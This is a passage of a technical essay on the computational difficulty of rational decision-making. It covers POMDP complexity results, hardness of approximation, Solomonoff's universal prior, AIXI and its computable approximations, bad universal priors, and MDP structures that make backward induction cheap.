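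Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied both kinds in their 1987 paper *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. MDPs were already known to be solvable in polynomial time. The paper shows that they are among the hardest problems in P, so running huge numbers of processors in parallel would probably not help much. With partial observation, the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete.

Short tables can be hard to deal with even though they have no room for all the settings of a formula, because the world state only has to track one clause. The game starts with a randomly chosen clause that the agent can't see. The agent and the coins set the variables as before, and at the end the agent loses one point if the hidden clause is false. The world state includes only the hidden clause, the position in the game, the last coin flip, and whether the clause is true yet. For 300 variables and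 1,000 clauses, that is about 1.2 million states instead of $2^{300}$ settings.

The agent sees the coins but not which clause the world picked, so its best expected reward is zero exactly when it can make every clause true however the coins fall. Deciding whether it can is PSPACE-complete. For the formula with four clauses, the best expected reward is $-1/16$. The agent's best strategy starts by making $x_1$ true and leaves one clause false a quarter of the time, and the world has picked that clause with probability one quarter.

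The secret clause is a hypothesis in the same sense as the good and bad lever machines. An agent that knew the clause could easily satisfy it. An agent that doesn't know it must find a single policy that does well under a thousand hypotheses at once, which is hard. Any prior that mixes hypotheses can become a POMDP in this way, with the true hypothesis as a hidden part of the world state.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that even unlimited computation in advance would most likely not let an agent, in general, follow an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while it acts. A designer therefore most likely can't solve the problem by running a supercomputer for years, storing the results, and giving the agent a fast program that consults them.

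To see why, suppose a world first gives the agent a random formula of a given length and then plays the game on that formula. The stored results must cover every formula of that length. There are exponentially many, but the agent can store only a polynomial amount of information.

### How much the agent can see

The difficulty depends on what the agent senses, but not in the way one might guess. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, combine earlier results with new proofs for several cases between full sight and none. For exact solutions with a finite horizon, they give the following classes:

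| What the agent senses | Complexity |
|---|---|
| The world state at every step (MDP) | In P |
| Nothing (blind MDP) | NP-complete |
| The world state with a fixed probability at each step, and otherwise nothing | NP-complete |
| Other sensations, with some chance of seeing the world state at each step | PSPACE-hard |
| Sensations of any kind (general POMDP) | PSPACE-complete |

An optimal policy is easier to compute for an agent that senses nothing than for one that senses a little, although the blind agent expects less reward. The blind agent's policy is a list of $N$ actions, which a computer can check quickly, so the problem is in NP. An agent with partial sight has to respond to an exponential number of histories, and its policy may be too long to write down.

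If the agent occasionally sees the state and otherwise senses nothing, its policy needs to depend only on the last state it saw, when it saw it, and the current time. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, the policy fits in a table of about 5 million entries, which is far fewer than the number of possible histories and again short enough for a computer to check.

In Bovy and colleagues' proof that the case in the fourth row is PSPACE-hard, the agent has an even chance of seeing the true state at each step, and once it has seen the secret clause, the rest of the problem is easy. The proof therefore relies on runs in which the agent never sees the true state. Over 50 steps, that happens about once in $10^{15}$ runs. An exact method has to get those runs right, but an agent that got them wrong would lose almost no expected utility.

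Solving a POMDP is easier, though still NP-complete, if the world's responses follow fixed rules and the agent is uncertain only about the initial state. On the other hand, Bovy and colleagues note that planning for the worst of several possible worlds is PSPACE-complete, even if each world on its own is an MDP and so easy to solve.

Limiting the agent to short policies helps only somewhat. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best short policy for a POMDP is complete for NP$^{\text{PP}}$, a class between NP and PSPACE. Even a computer that guessed the policy would still have to calculate the policy's expected reward, which can be as hard as deciding whether at least half of the settings of a formula's variables make it true.

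If the horizon is infinite, there may be no algorithm that solves the exact problem. Planners often handle infinite horizons by discounting, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1. Bovy and colleagues cite a proof that the discounted problem is undecidable for POMDPs, meaning that no program can always tell whether some policy reaches a given threshold.

A program can still approximate the best value as closely as needed by planning over enough steps. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first hundred steps adds less than 0.0003 to the total, so solving the problem for those hundred steps gives the best value to within that margin. But no program can always decide whether the exact value exceeds a given threshold. Omohundro's agent avoids this problem because its horizon is finite. AIXI's actions are incomputable for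 a different reason, the breadth of its prior.

### Settling for an approximate answer

If exact calculation is hard only because of rare runs or tiny differences, a designer could settle for a nearly optimal action. This works for some problems, but others are hard even to approximate.

The evidence is a theorem about stochastic satisfiability that Feigenbaum presents. For every problem in PSPACE, a fast translation turns each question into a formula. If the answer to the question is yes, the agent can make the formula true with certainty, and if it is no, the agent's best chance of making it true is below $2^{-n^{\epsilon}}$, where $n$ is the number of variables and $\epsilon$ can be any number less than 1. With 400 variables and $\epsilon=\tfrac12$, that chance is less than one in a million.

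A program that could roughly estimate the agent's chances could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE. So could a program that chose only roughly the right actions. Suppose the agent can first choose between playing this game and taking a sure utility of 0.5, and the program guarantees a policy within 0.4 of the best. If the formula is of the first kind, the best policy is worth 1, so the program must play. If it is of the second kind, playing is worth almost nothing, so the program must take the 0.5. We can therefore tell from the first action which kind of formula it is, and that problem is PSPACE-hard.

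*Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues) proves similar results for problems that look more natural. One is a solitaire version of Mah-Jongg, where the player removes matching pairs of tiles and some tiles start hidden under others. Even estimating the best chance of winning to within a factor of $n^c$, for some constant $c$, is PSPACE-hard. Another is crossing a network whose links may fail along the way, with probabilities that depend on the traveller's location.

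How closely an agent can approximate the best score depends a good deal on the utility function. Suppose the agent in the coin game gets a point for each true clause, instead of a single point only if all are true. If each clause contains three different variables, an agent that sets its own variables at random makes seven eighths of the clauses true on average, so it gets at least seven eighths of the best possible score without planning. But Condon and colleagues show that there is a fixed fraction below 1 beyond which approximating the best score is PSPACE-hard.

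Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk's 2001 paper *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the POMDP problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best one unless complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are the same. Sampling the world's responses can make the running time of a good approximation independent of the number of possible sensations, but that time still grows exponentially with the horizon in the worst case.

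### What is proved and what is conjectured

The black-box bounds and the results for some problems with short descriptions need no unproved assumption. Suppose short rules describe a world of on-off variables, like the house with 30 lights, and the agent may take any number of steps to reach a goal. Littman proved in 1997 that deciding whether the agent can succeed with a given probability is EXP-complete. Since P and EXP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem.

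Bernstein and colleagues study a team of two agents who share a goal but receive different sensations, with all the probabilities and rewards given in tables. Finding the team's best joint policy is at least as hard as every problem in EXP, even when the horizon is shorter than the number of world states, so this problem has no polynomial-time algorithm either.

The results for a single agent with a moderate horizon do rest on a conjecture. They show that a polynomial-time method exists only if P equals PSPACE, and in late November 2026 that question still seemed to be open. A proof that the two classes are equal would also make P equal to NP, and Basu and Sabin treat P versus NP as unsettled in their article of 28 November. A proof that P and PSPACE differ would be a weaker result than P ≠ NP, but the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) mentions no such proof in *I’ve been drinking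 wine in my kitchen*, a post of 24 November about the latest AI proofs in the field. Aaronson put the chance that P and NP differ at 96%. If P and NP differ, P and PSPACE must too, so the chance that P and PSPACE differ should be at least as high.

Even a proof that P and PSPACE differ would not show that the agent needs exponential time, because many running times, such as $2^{\sqrt n}$, lie between polynomial and exponential. Until October 2026, many theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to rule these out for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of the variables makes a formula true when each clause has at most three variables. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic then refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables. The method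 also counts the settings that make the formula true, so it solves games in which coin flips set every variable. The agent's game alternates between choices and coin flips, and counting alone doesn't solve such games.

The refutation is a good reason not to treat exponential time as certain for the agent's problem, but it doesn't give designers a faster program. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that its algorithm just tries every setting unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

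## A prior over every computable environment

If an agent's prior gives the true hypothesis zero probability, evidence can never raise that probability, and searching faster for the rational action doesn't help. One way to avoid this is to include every hypothesis a computer program can express, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. AIXI is the rational agent that uses this prior. Its designer doesn't have to list hypotheses, but nobody can compute the prior exactly.

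### Solomonoff's prior

Take a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program, and write programs as strings of bits. Each program $q$ represents a possible world. It reads the agent's actions and prints sensations, and it must print $S_t$ before it reads $A_t$. The probability of a run of sensations is the total weight of the programs that print it:

$$P(S_{1:N}\mid A_{1:N-1})=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,A_{1:N-1})=S_{1:N}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

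Here $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program $q$ in bits. The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the chance of writing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves it. Solomonoff's version only predicted sequences, and Hutter added actions. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* traces the idea of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence to Epicurus, and the preference for the simplest to Ockham.

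The agent learns by eliminating programs. Suppose that on some computer, the programs for "the lever always pays" and "the lever never pays" are each 10 bits long, and the program for "the lever pays on every third turn" is 14 bits long. The third program starts with one-sixteenth the weight of either of the others. If the agent loses twice and then wins, only the third program remains.

Each program is deterministic, but the prior still covers noisy worlds. For example, a short program of $c$ bits can print whatever bits come after it. For $n$ payoffs there are $2^n$ ways to continue it, each with weight $2^{-(c+n)}$, so their total weight is $2^{-c}$. Each payoff, win or loss, eliminates half of the remaining continuations, so together they give a win and a loss equal probability, as with a fair coin.

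The agent needs little extra data to learn a complicated environment, because a true program that is 20 bits longer than the fair-coin program becomes equally probable after 20 payoffs. Veness and colleagues give a general bound on the expected sum of squared errors in the agent's predicted probabilities. Over the agent's whole life, however long, this sum is at most $K\ln 2$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 693. An important limitation is that the bound covers only predictions about the actions the agent actually takes.

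### AIXI and what it is best at

AIXI is the formula for rational action with this prior and a sum of rewards. In Omohundro's order of turns, with a reward included in every sensation, it is

$$A_t=\operatorname*{argmax}_{A_t}\sum_{S_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{A_{N-1}}\sum_{S_N}\big[r(S_{t+1})+\dots+r(S_N)\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,A_{1:N-1})=S_{1:N}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The maximising and averaging are ordinary expectimax. The designer supplies only the possible sensations and actions, the horizon and the computer $U$.

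No agent has a higher expected total reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. No agent could, because different environments can reward opposite choices. Suppose that in one world the left door leads to a reward at every later step and the right door leads to nothing, and in another world the doors are swapped. An agent that can't tell the worlds apart will miss the rewards in one of them. AIXI picks the door that leads to rewards in whichever world has the shorter program.

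AIXI is defined to maximise this average, so the result means little unless the weights are good. Hutter therefore also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy passes this test, including doing nothing. If a rival does better than the agent in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Some computable environment produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the agent's action and 0 forever after the rival's, so the rival does worse there.

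Laurent Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI sometimes never learns to act as well as an agent that knew the true environment from the start. AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. If it wrongly expects an action to be bad, it may never take that action and so never find out that it was wrong.

### Bad universal priors

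Any universal computer can run another's programs using an interpreter, so replacing $U$ with another universal computer changes the length of the shortest program for a world by at most the length of an interpreter. For prediction, this adds only a constant to the bound on errors, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". It scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and starts with any computable policy, such as always pulling lever L. In an environment called hell, the agent receives the sensations an ordinary universal prior would predict as long as it pulls L, but once it does anything else, every later reward is zero. The dogmatic prior gives hell a weight of $\tfrac12$ and the ordinary prior a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is also universal, and some computer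 $U$ produces it.

Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1. Hell then has ten times the weight of the ordinary prior, or 10/11 of the total. While the agent pulls L, both make the same predictions, so experience doesn't change these shares. If the agent pulls R, it gets nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so R is worth at most $1/11$, or about 0.09. The agent therefore keeps pulling L as long as L's expected reward under the ordinary prior is more than 0.1 per step. If L gives a reward of 1 60% of the time and R always does, the agent can collect an average of 0.6 per step forever without ever trying R.

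The agent can even do worse than chance. Suppose it earns one point for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right. The agent then averages a third of a point per bit, while random guessing would average half a point. An agent that cares only about its next reward is immune, because hell lowers only the rewards after that one.

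The result is stronger for agents with a finite horizon, such as Omohundro's. For any policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows exactly that policy, so the definition of AIXI rules out no behaviour until someone chooses $U$.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior". Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons at each step, with a horizon of $m$ steps. The computer first reads $m$ random bits and uses one at each step to decide whether to swap the buttons. The agent therefore learns nothing about step 2 from what a button did at step 1, and both buttons have the same expected utility at every step.

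### Can anything rule them out?

Leike and Hutter call these computers unnatural, and nobody would build an agent on one by accident, but it is hard to say what a natural computer is. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank computers by how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring $U$ and some standard computer to have short interpreters for each other would hardly exclude the dogmatic computer. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the dogmatic computer can run ordinary programs with only 4 extra bits. For the standard computer to simulate the dogmatic one, the interpreter mostly has to describe the favoured policy, and "always pull L" is a short description. Somebody would also have to choose the standard computer.

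Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than maximizing expected utility would require. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the optimum whichever universal computer defines its prior. But it has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It could also meet this standard of optimality by getting stuck in a trap, because once no good outcome is possible, even a policy that yields very little utility is optimal.

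A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, suggests a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent and forces it to try things. This works in the example above, because if the operator makes the agent pull R and it gets a reward, hell is ruled out and the agent no longer has that reason to avoid R. However, a prior can put most of its weight on a hell that punishes only departures after step 1,000,000. For any length of learning phase that the operator fixes in advance, some universal prior will still make the agent avoid departures after the phase ends.

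The problem goes away if the designer admits only hypotheses in which every mistake is recoverable, and if the agent gives weight to an ever longer future. Under these conditions, the agent's behaviour in a Markov decision process approaches the optimum. But the designer is then choosing among hypotheses again, and has to be right that the world contains no traps.

I think this is the most serious objection to AIXI as a standard of rationality, because it doesn't depend on computing power.

 

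### Why nobody can compute AIXI's actions

To calculate this prior exactly, a computer would have to find every program that prints a given sequence of sensations. Some programs run for a very long time without printing the next sensation, and no general method can determine whether such a program will eventually print it. This is a form of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

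A computer can still approximate the prior from below. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps, and so on, adding a program's weight to the total once that program has printed the right sensations. The total never falls and converges to the true probability, but there is no general way to tell how far below it the total still is.

Suppose that after a trillion steps, lever L has a score of 0.30 and R has 0.28, and a 5-bit program with weight 1/32 (about 0.031) is still running. If it eventually prints a run in which R earns a reward of 1, R takes the lead. Unless two actions tie exactly, the leader eventually stops changing, but no signal shows when this has happened. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* therefore describes AIXI as only "limit-computable".

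No program returns AIXI's action for every history and horizon, however long it runs. This is a worse problem than exponential time. With a computable prior, the exact calculation for a horizon of 60 would take impractically many years, but it would eventually finish.

### AIXItl

Hutter's own computable version, AIXI*tl*, searches over programs that choose actions rather than programs that model the world. As Veness and colleagues describe it, in each cycle it runs all programs shorter than a length $l$ for up to $t$ steps, and takes the action of the program with the highest provable lower bound on its value. Requiring a proof prevents a bad program from being selected because its estimate of its own value is too high.

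There are about $2^l$ programs to run, so each action takes on the order of $t\,2^l$ steps, not counting the initial search for proofs. Each program does its own planning, so the exponent no longer contains the horizon, but it does contain the program length $l$. With $l=100$, about twelve characters of text, and a billion steps per program, a machine doing $10^{18}$ operations a second would need 40 trillion years for each action.

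Universal priors can also make this agent fail. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXI*tl* from taking any action.

### The Monte Carlo approximation

In 2010 Veness and colleagues built the first approximation of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. They made two simplifications:

- For the prior, they replaced all programs with prediction trees that look only at the most recent bits of the history, between 32 and 96 of them in the tests. Simpler trees get more weight, and a method called context tree weighting averages over all the trees in time proportional to their depth.
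- For planning, they replaced the full expectimax calculation with a search that samples possible futures.

They tested the agent on nine small games without telling it the rules. In the tiger game, for example, one door hides a pot of gold worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger that takes away 100. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens for the tiger, and it hears the correct location 85% of the time. Opening a door after one report loses 6.5 points on average, while opening it after two matching reports gains 6.7, so the agent has to learn to keep listening after the first report.

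The agent came close to optimal play on eight of the games:

| Game | Average reward per step | Steps of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Extended tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 seconds |
| 4×4 grid | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
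| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The scores use a different scale in each game. In tic-tac-toe, a win is worth 2 points and takes at least three moves, so the best possible average is 0.67 points per move. In three-card Kuhn poker, the best possible average against the agent's opponent is 1/18, or 0.056, per round.

The ninth game was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ underlying states, in which the agent sensed only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

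These games mostly tested prediction. When Veness and colleagues replaced the search with a cruder planner that compares only the possible next actions and then plays at random, the scores barely changed on most games. The exception was extended tiger, where the agent has to sit down to listen and stand up to open a door, and the cruder planner scored −0.97.

Both simplifications bring back problems that AIXI was supposed to solve. The prior leaves out any rule that depends on something the agent saw more than 96 bits ago, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. The agent also planned at most 12 steps ahead, too few for exploration to look worthwhile, so the researchers had to make it choose some actions at random. In tic-tac-toe it began by choosing 99.99% of its moves at random.

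### Utility functions with no best policy

Some utility functions have no optimal policy when the horizon is infinite. Cole Wyeth and Hutter give an example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which extends AIXI to utility functions other than sums of rewards.

Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ earns $1-1/t$. Pressing at step 2 earns 0.5, at step 10 earns 0.9, and at step 100 earns 0.99. Pressing one step later always earns more, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing, so for any policy the designer picks, another policy earns more.

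A jump in the utility function causes the problem. The longer the agent waits before pressing, the more its history resembles one in which it never presses, yet the utility approaches 1 as the wait grows and is 0 if the agent never presses. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which rules out such jumps. Discounting also solves the problem here. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, the best time to press is step 4. Omohundro's agent doesn't have this problem because its finite horizon gives it a last useful moment to press.

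The paper also reconsiders the programs in AIXI's prior that stop printing sensations. These are usually taken to mean that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the agent could instead treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and assume the worst continuation. The reading can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always earns 1, while action 2 earns 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the sensations before the reward arrives. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3, so the agent chooses it instead.

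### An agent without a model of the world

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that does not plan. For each available action, AIQI predicts how much reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps if it takes that action and then behaves as usual. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except on a small fraction of steps, when it acts at random. Its prior covers rules for predicting these totals instead of programs that model the world. Each total is known only $H$ steps later, so AIQI records past totals at intervals long enough for each one to be complete.

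Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually performs within any chosen margin of the best possible policy. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can do this for margins below a quarter of the reward scale. But AIQI's guarantee compares it only with the best policy from its current situation, so an agent that has fallen into a trap while acting at random can meet the guarantee and still do badly.

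The proof also requires AIQI's prior to include the true rule for its future rewards. Those rewards depend on its actions, which depend on its predictions, which depend on the prior. The known way to resolve this circularity uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, so the ideal AIQI is no more practical than AIXI.

AIQI can also fail when it learns from somebody else's behaviour. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for pressing button 1 at every step, 0 for starting with button 1 and later pressing another, and 0.2 for starting with any other button. In the records, people who start with button 1 keep pressing it to the end only 10% of the time. AIQI learns that starting with button 1 is worth 0.1, so it starts with another button and gets 0.2. AIXI can use the same records to work out that it should press button 1 at every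 step.

Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with the Monte Carlo agent in a small experiment on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. AIQI earned more reward with the same limited computing time because it skips the search. The Monte Carlo agent can still play optimally if it gets orders of magnitude more computation.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, but AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains another AIXI is outside the prior. If two AIXIs met, neither would have the true hypothesis in its prior. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to build a prior that includes such worlds. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent inside it, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its sensations.

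The agent's own action then becomes evidence about the world. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its action as an input defects. Meulemans and colleagues' agent can expect its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Solomonoff's weights favor this reasoning even when nobody tells the agent about the copy, because shorter programs get more weight. If the agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it needs a program almost 1,000 bits shorter than a universe with two unrelated agents of that size.

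The umbrella-carrying agent went wrong by treating its choice as evidence about the weather. This kind of inference is easier to defend here because both players run the same program, but causal decision theorists still reject it.

### AIXI as an upper bound

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the end point of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence. The scale uses a measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, an agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, and computable agents can only approach it. Brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computation to make steady gains.

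The bound applies to the average, so a specialised system such as a large neural network can beat AIXI on a particular benchmark. Genewein and colleagues expect AIXI to do better once the set of tasks is broad enough and both systems have learned from the same data.

The scale also depends on $U$. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on one computer can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score uses another. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of $U$ may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources. This should help with prediction, but the dogmatic prior can persist after any amount of data in which nobody departs from the favoured policy.

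## Problems whose structure makes the exact action cheap

A designer who knows more about the problem can replace AIXI's uncomputable prior with a narrower one, and the exact rational action then sometimes takes a fraction of a second to compute. This happens when many histories leave the agent in the same position, because the program has to solve each position only once.

### When two histories can merge

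Expectimax treats every history as a new problem. Two histories of the same length, $h$ and $h'$, pose the same problem if:

- every continuation $f$ of the sensations has the same probability after $h$ as after $h'$, whatever the agent goes on to do; and
- there are constants $a$ and $b$, with $b$ positive, such that $U(h,f)=a+b\,U(h',f)$ for every $f$.

The best action after $h$ is then also the best action after $h'$, since rescaling a utility function never changes a choice.

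A utility function that sums rewards always meets the second condition, because the rewards already collected add the same constant to the value of every action. If utility is instead the square root of that sum, the condition fails. Suppose the agent can take a sure 1.5 or toss a coin for 4 or nothing. If it has earned nothing so far, the sure payment has expected utility $\sqrt{1.5}\approx 1.22$ and the coin toss has 1, so it should take the payment. If it has already earned 100, the values are 10.075 and 10.099, so it should toss the coin. The program therefore has to treat histories with different totals separately.

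Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general test for agents with summed rewards. They call a summary of the history an information state if, for each action, it determines the expected next reward and the probabilities of the next summary. They prove that working backwards over such summaries gives exactly the same values as working backwards over full histories. The full history is an information state, so the designer has to find a smaller one.

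An information state doesn't have to predict every sensation. If a television in the corner shows random static that affects neither the rewards nor the rest of the room, the agent can ignore it, even though the earlier pictures may help predict the next one.

A designer can try this on a small version of the problem with a program that lists every history of up to five or six steps, compares their continuations, and counts the groups of histories that can merge. If the number of groups levels off or grows slowly, there is probably a shortcut, and looking at the groups often suggests the right summary. If the number keeps multiplying by almost $SA$ at every step, merging won't help.

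### Backward induction

In an MDP with summed rewards, the current world state and the time are a sufficient summary. Richard Bellman's method, backward induction, computes one value for each state at each step:

$$V_t(x)=\max_a\Big[r(x,a)+\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,V_{t+1}(x')\Big]$$

Here $V_t(x)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from step $t$ onwards if the world is in state $x$, and $r(x,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in that state. The value after the last decision is zero.

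Suppose a machine is either sound or worn, and at each step its owner can run it or repair it. Running a sound machine earns 10 and leaves it worn half the time. Running a worn machine earns 4 and leaves it worn. A repair costs 4 and makes the machine sound for the next step. Running a sound machine is always best, so the only question is what to do with a worn one:

| Decisions left | Worn: run now | Worn: repair now | Value if worn | Value if sound |
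|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 27.75 |

Each row depends only on the row above it. For example, with three decisions left, a repair costs 4 and leaves a sound machine with two decisions left. That machine is worth 17, so repairing is worth 17 − 4 = 13. The owner should repair a worn machine only if at least three decisions remain.

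At each of $N$ steps, the program goes through $X$ states and $A$ actions, and for each state-action pair it sums over $X$ possible next states, so it does about $N X^2 A$ operations in total. If $N$, $X$ and $A$ are all at most $K$, the total is of order $K^4$. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) give this figure in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. With ten states, ten actions and a horizon of 60, backward induction takes about 60,000 operations. An ordinary computer can do these in well under a millisecond, whereas the full tree would have taken the supercomputer more than $10^{92}$ years.

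The assumption that fails most often is that the state includes everything relevant. Suppose a machine that has had several repairs wears out faster than a new one. The state "sound" then groups together machines with different chances of wearing out. The designer can detect this by comparing new and repaired sound machines in the records. If 50% of the new ones wear out at the next step but 80% of the repaired ones do, the state has to include the number of repairs. Otherwise, the agent will keep earning less than its calculated value.

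### Utility that depends on the whole run

A simple prior doesn't guarantee that the exact action is quick to compute. Suppose each sensation repeats the agent's last action, and $U$ is an arbitrary table over complete sequences. As with the lock's codes, looking up the utility of one sequence gives no information about the others, so a program has to read the whole table. The agent's future sensations depend only on its future actions, but the program still can't merge histories, because the utilities of the possible continuations may differ from one history to another.

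Most useful utility functions need much less memory than this. If the office robot is rewarded only for the first cup of coffee, its state needs one extra bit to record whether it has already delivered a cup. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) adds information to the state in this way to turn a problem with history-dependent rewards into an ordinary MDP.

For more complicated conditions, *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) translates each condition into an automaton, which moves between a few states as events occur. Suppose a robot earns a reward for visiting the post room and then the office. The automaton needs three states: no progress, post room visited, and task complete. If the building has 100 locations, the new MDP has 300 states, one for each pairing of a location with an automaton state.

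An agent can also store a running number instead of a long history. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) considers an agent that combines several objectives with different discount rates, so the right weight for each objective depends on the past. Storing the last $H$ steps could require on the order of $(X+A)^H$ states, but the agent only needs to store one number for each objective.

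In other problems, utility depends on how often the agent visits each state. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) turns these problems into an MDP whose states include the visit frequencies so far. With ten states, a run of 20 steps has about 10 million possible sets of visit counts. That is far fewer than the $10^{20}$ possible state sequences, but still a lot for such a short run.

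The most common mistake designers make here is assuming that a separate reward for each step can express what they want. This usually shows in the agent's behaviour, as when the robot brings a tenth cup of coffee. Adding memory to the state fixes this, but each added bit doubles the number of states, so twenty independent conditions that each need one bit make the state space about a million times larger.

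### Counting wins and losses

An agent can sometimes merge histories even when it doesn't know how the world works. Suppose there are two levers, each with a fixed but unknown chance of winning, and the prior treats every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely, independently for each lever. A particular sequence of $s$ wins and $f$ losses on one lever then has probability

$$\frac{s!\,f!}{(s+f+1)!}$$

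The order of a lever's wins and losses makes no difference. A win followed by two losses has probability 1/12, and so do two losses followed by a win. After either sequence, the chance that the next pull wins is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)=2/5$, where $s$ is the number of wins and $f$ the number of losses. If utility is the total number of wins, the agent therefore needs to remember only four numbers to choose its next pull, the wins and losses on each lever.

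| Pulls so far | Histories | Different counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 64 | 20 |
| 4 | 256 | 35 |
| 20 | 1,099,511,627,776 | 1,771 |

After $n$ pulls there are $4^n$ possible histories, because each pull has two possible levers and two possible results, but there are only $\binom{n+3}{3}$ ways to divide the $n$ pulls among the four counts. From the start to the 20th pull, the agent can encounter 10,626 different sets of counts, so backward induction is easy.

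Exact calculation for the two-armed bandit was feasible even in the 1960s. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), Bellman proposed the method in 1956 for one known and one unknown lever, and Gluss extended it to two unknown levers in 1962. In 1964, Steck ran the calculation on a Univac 1105 computer, with a cut-off at 25 pulls.

*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a trial in which each stage adds one result for each of two treatments, and the researchers decide when to stop. After $k$ stages there are $(k+1)^2$ possible pairs of success counts, so the whole calculation for $T$ stages takes on the order of $T^3$ evaluations. The researchers can't merge pairs that have the same estimated difference between the treatments, because the value of continuing the trial can differ between those pairs.

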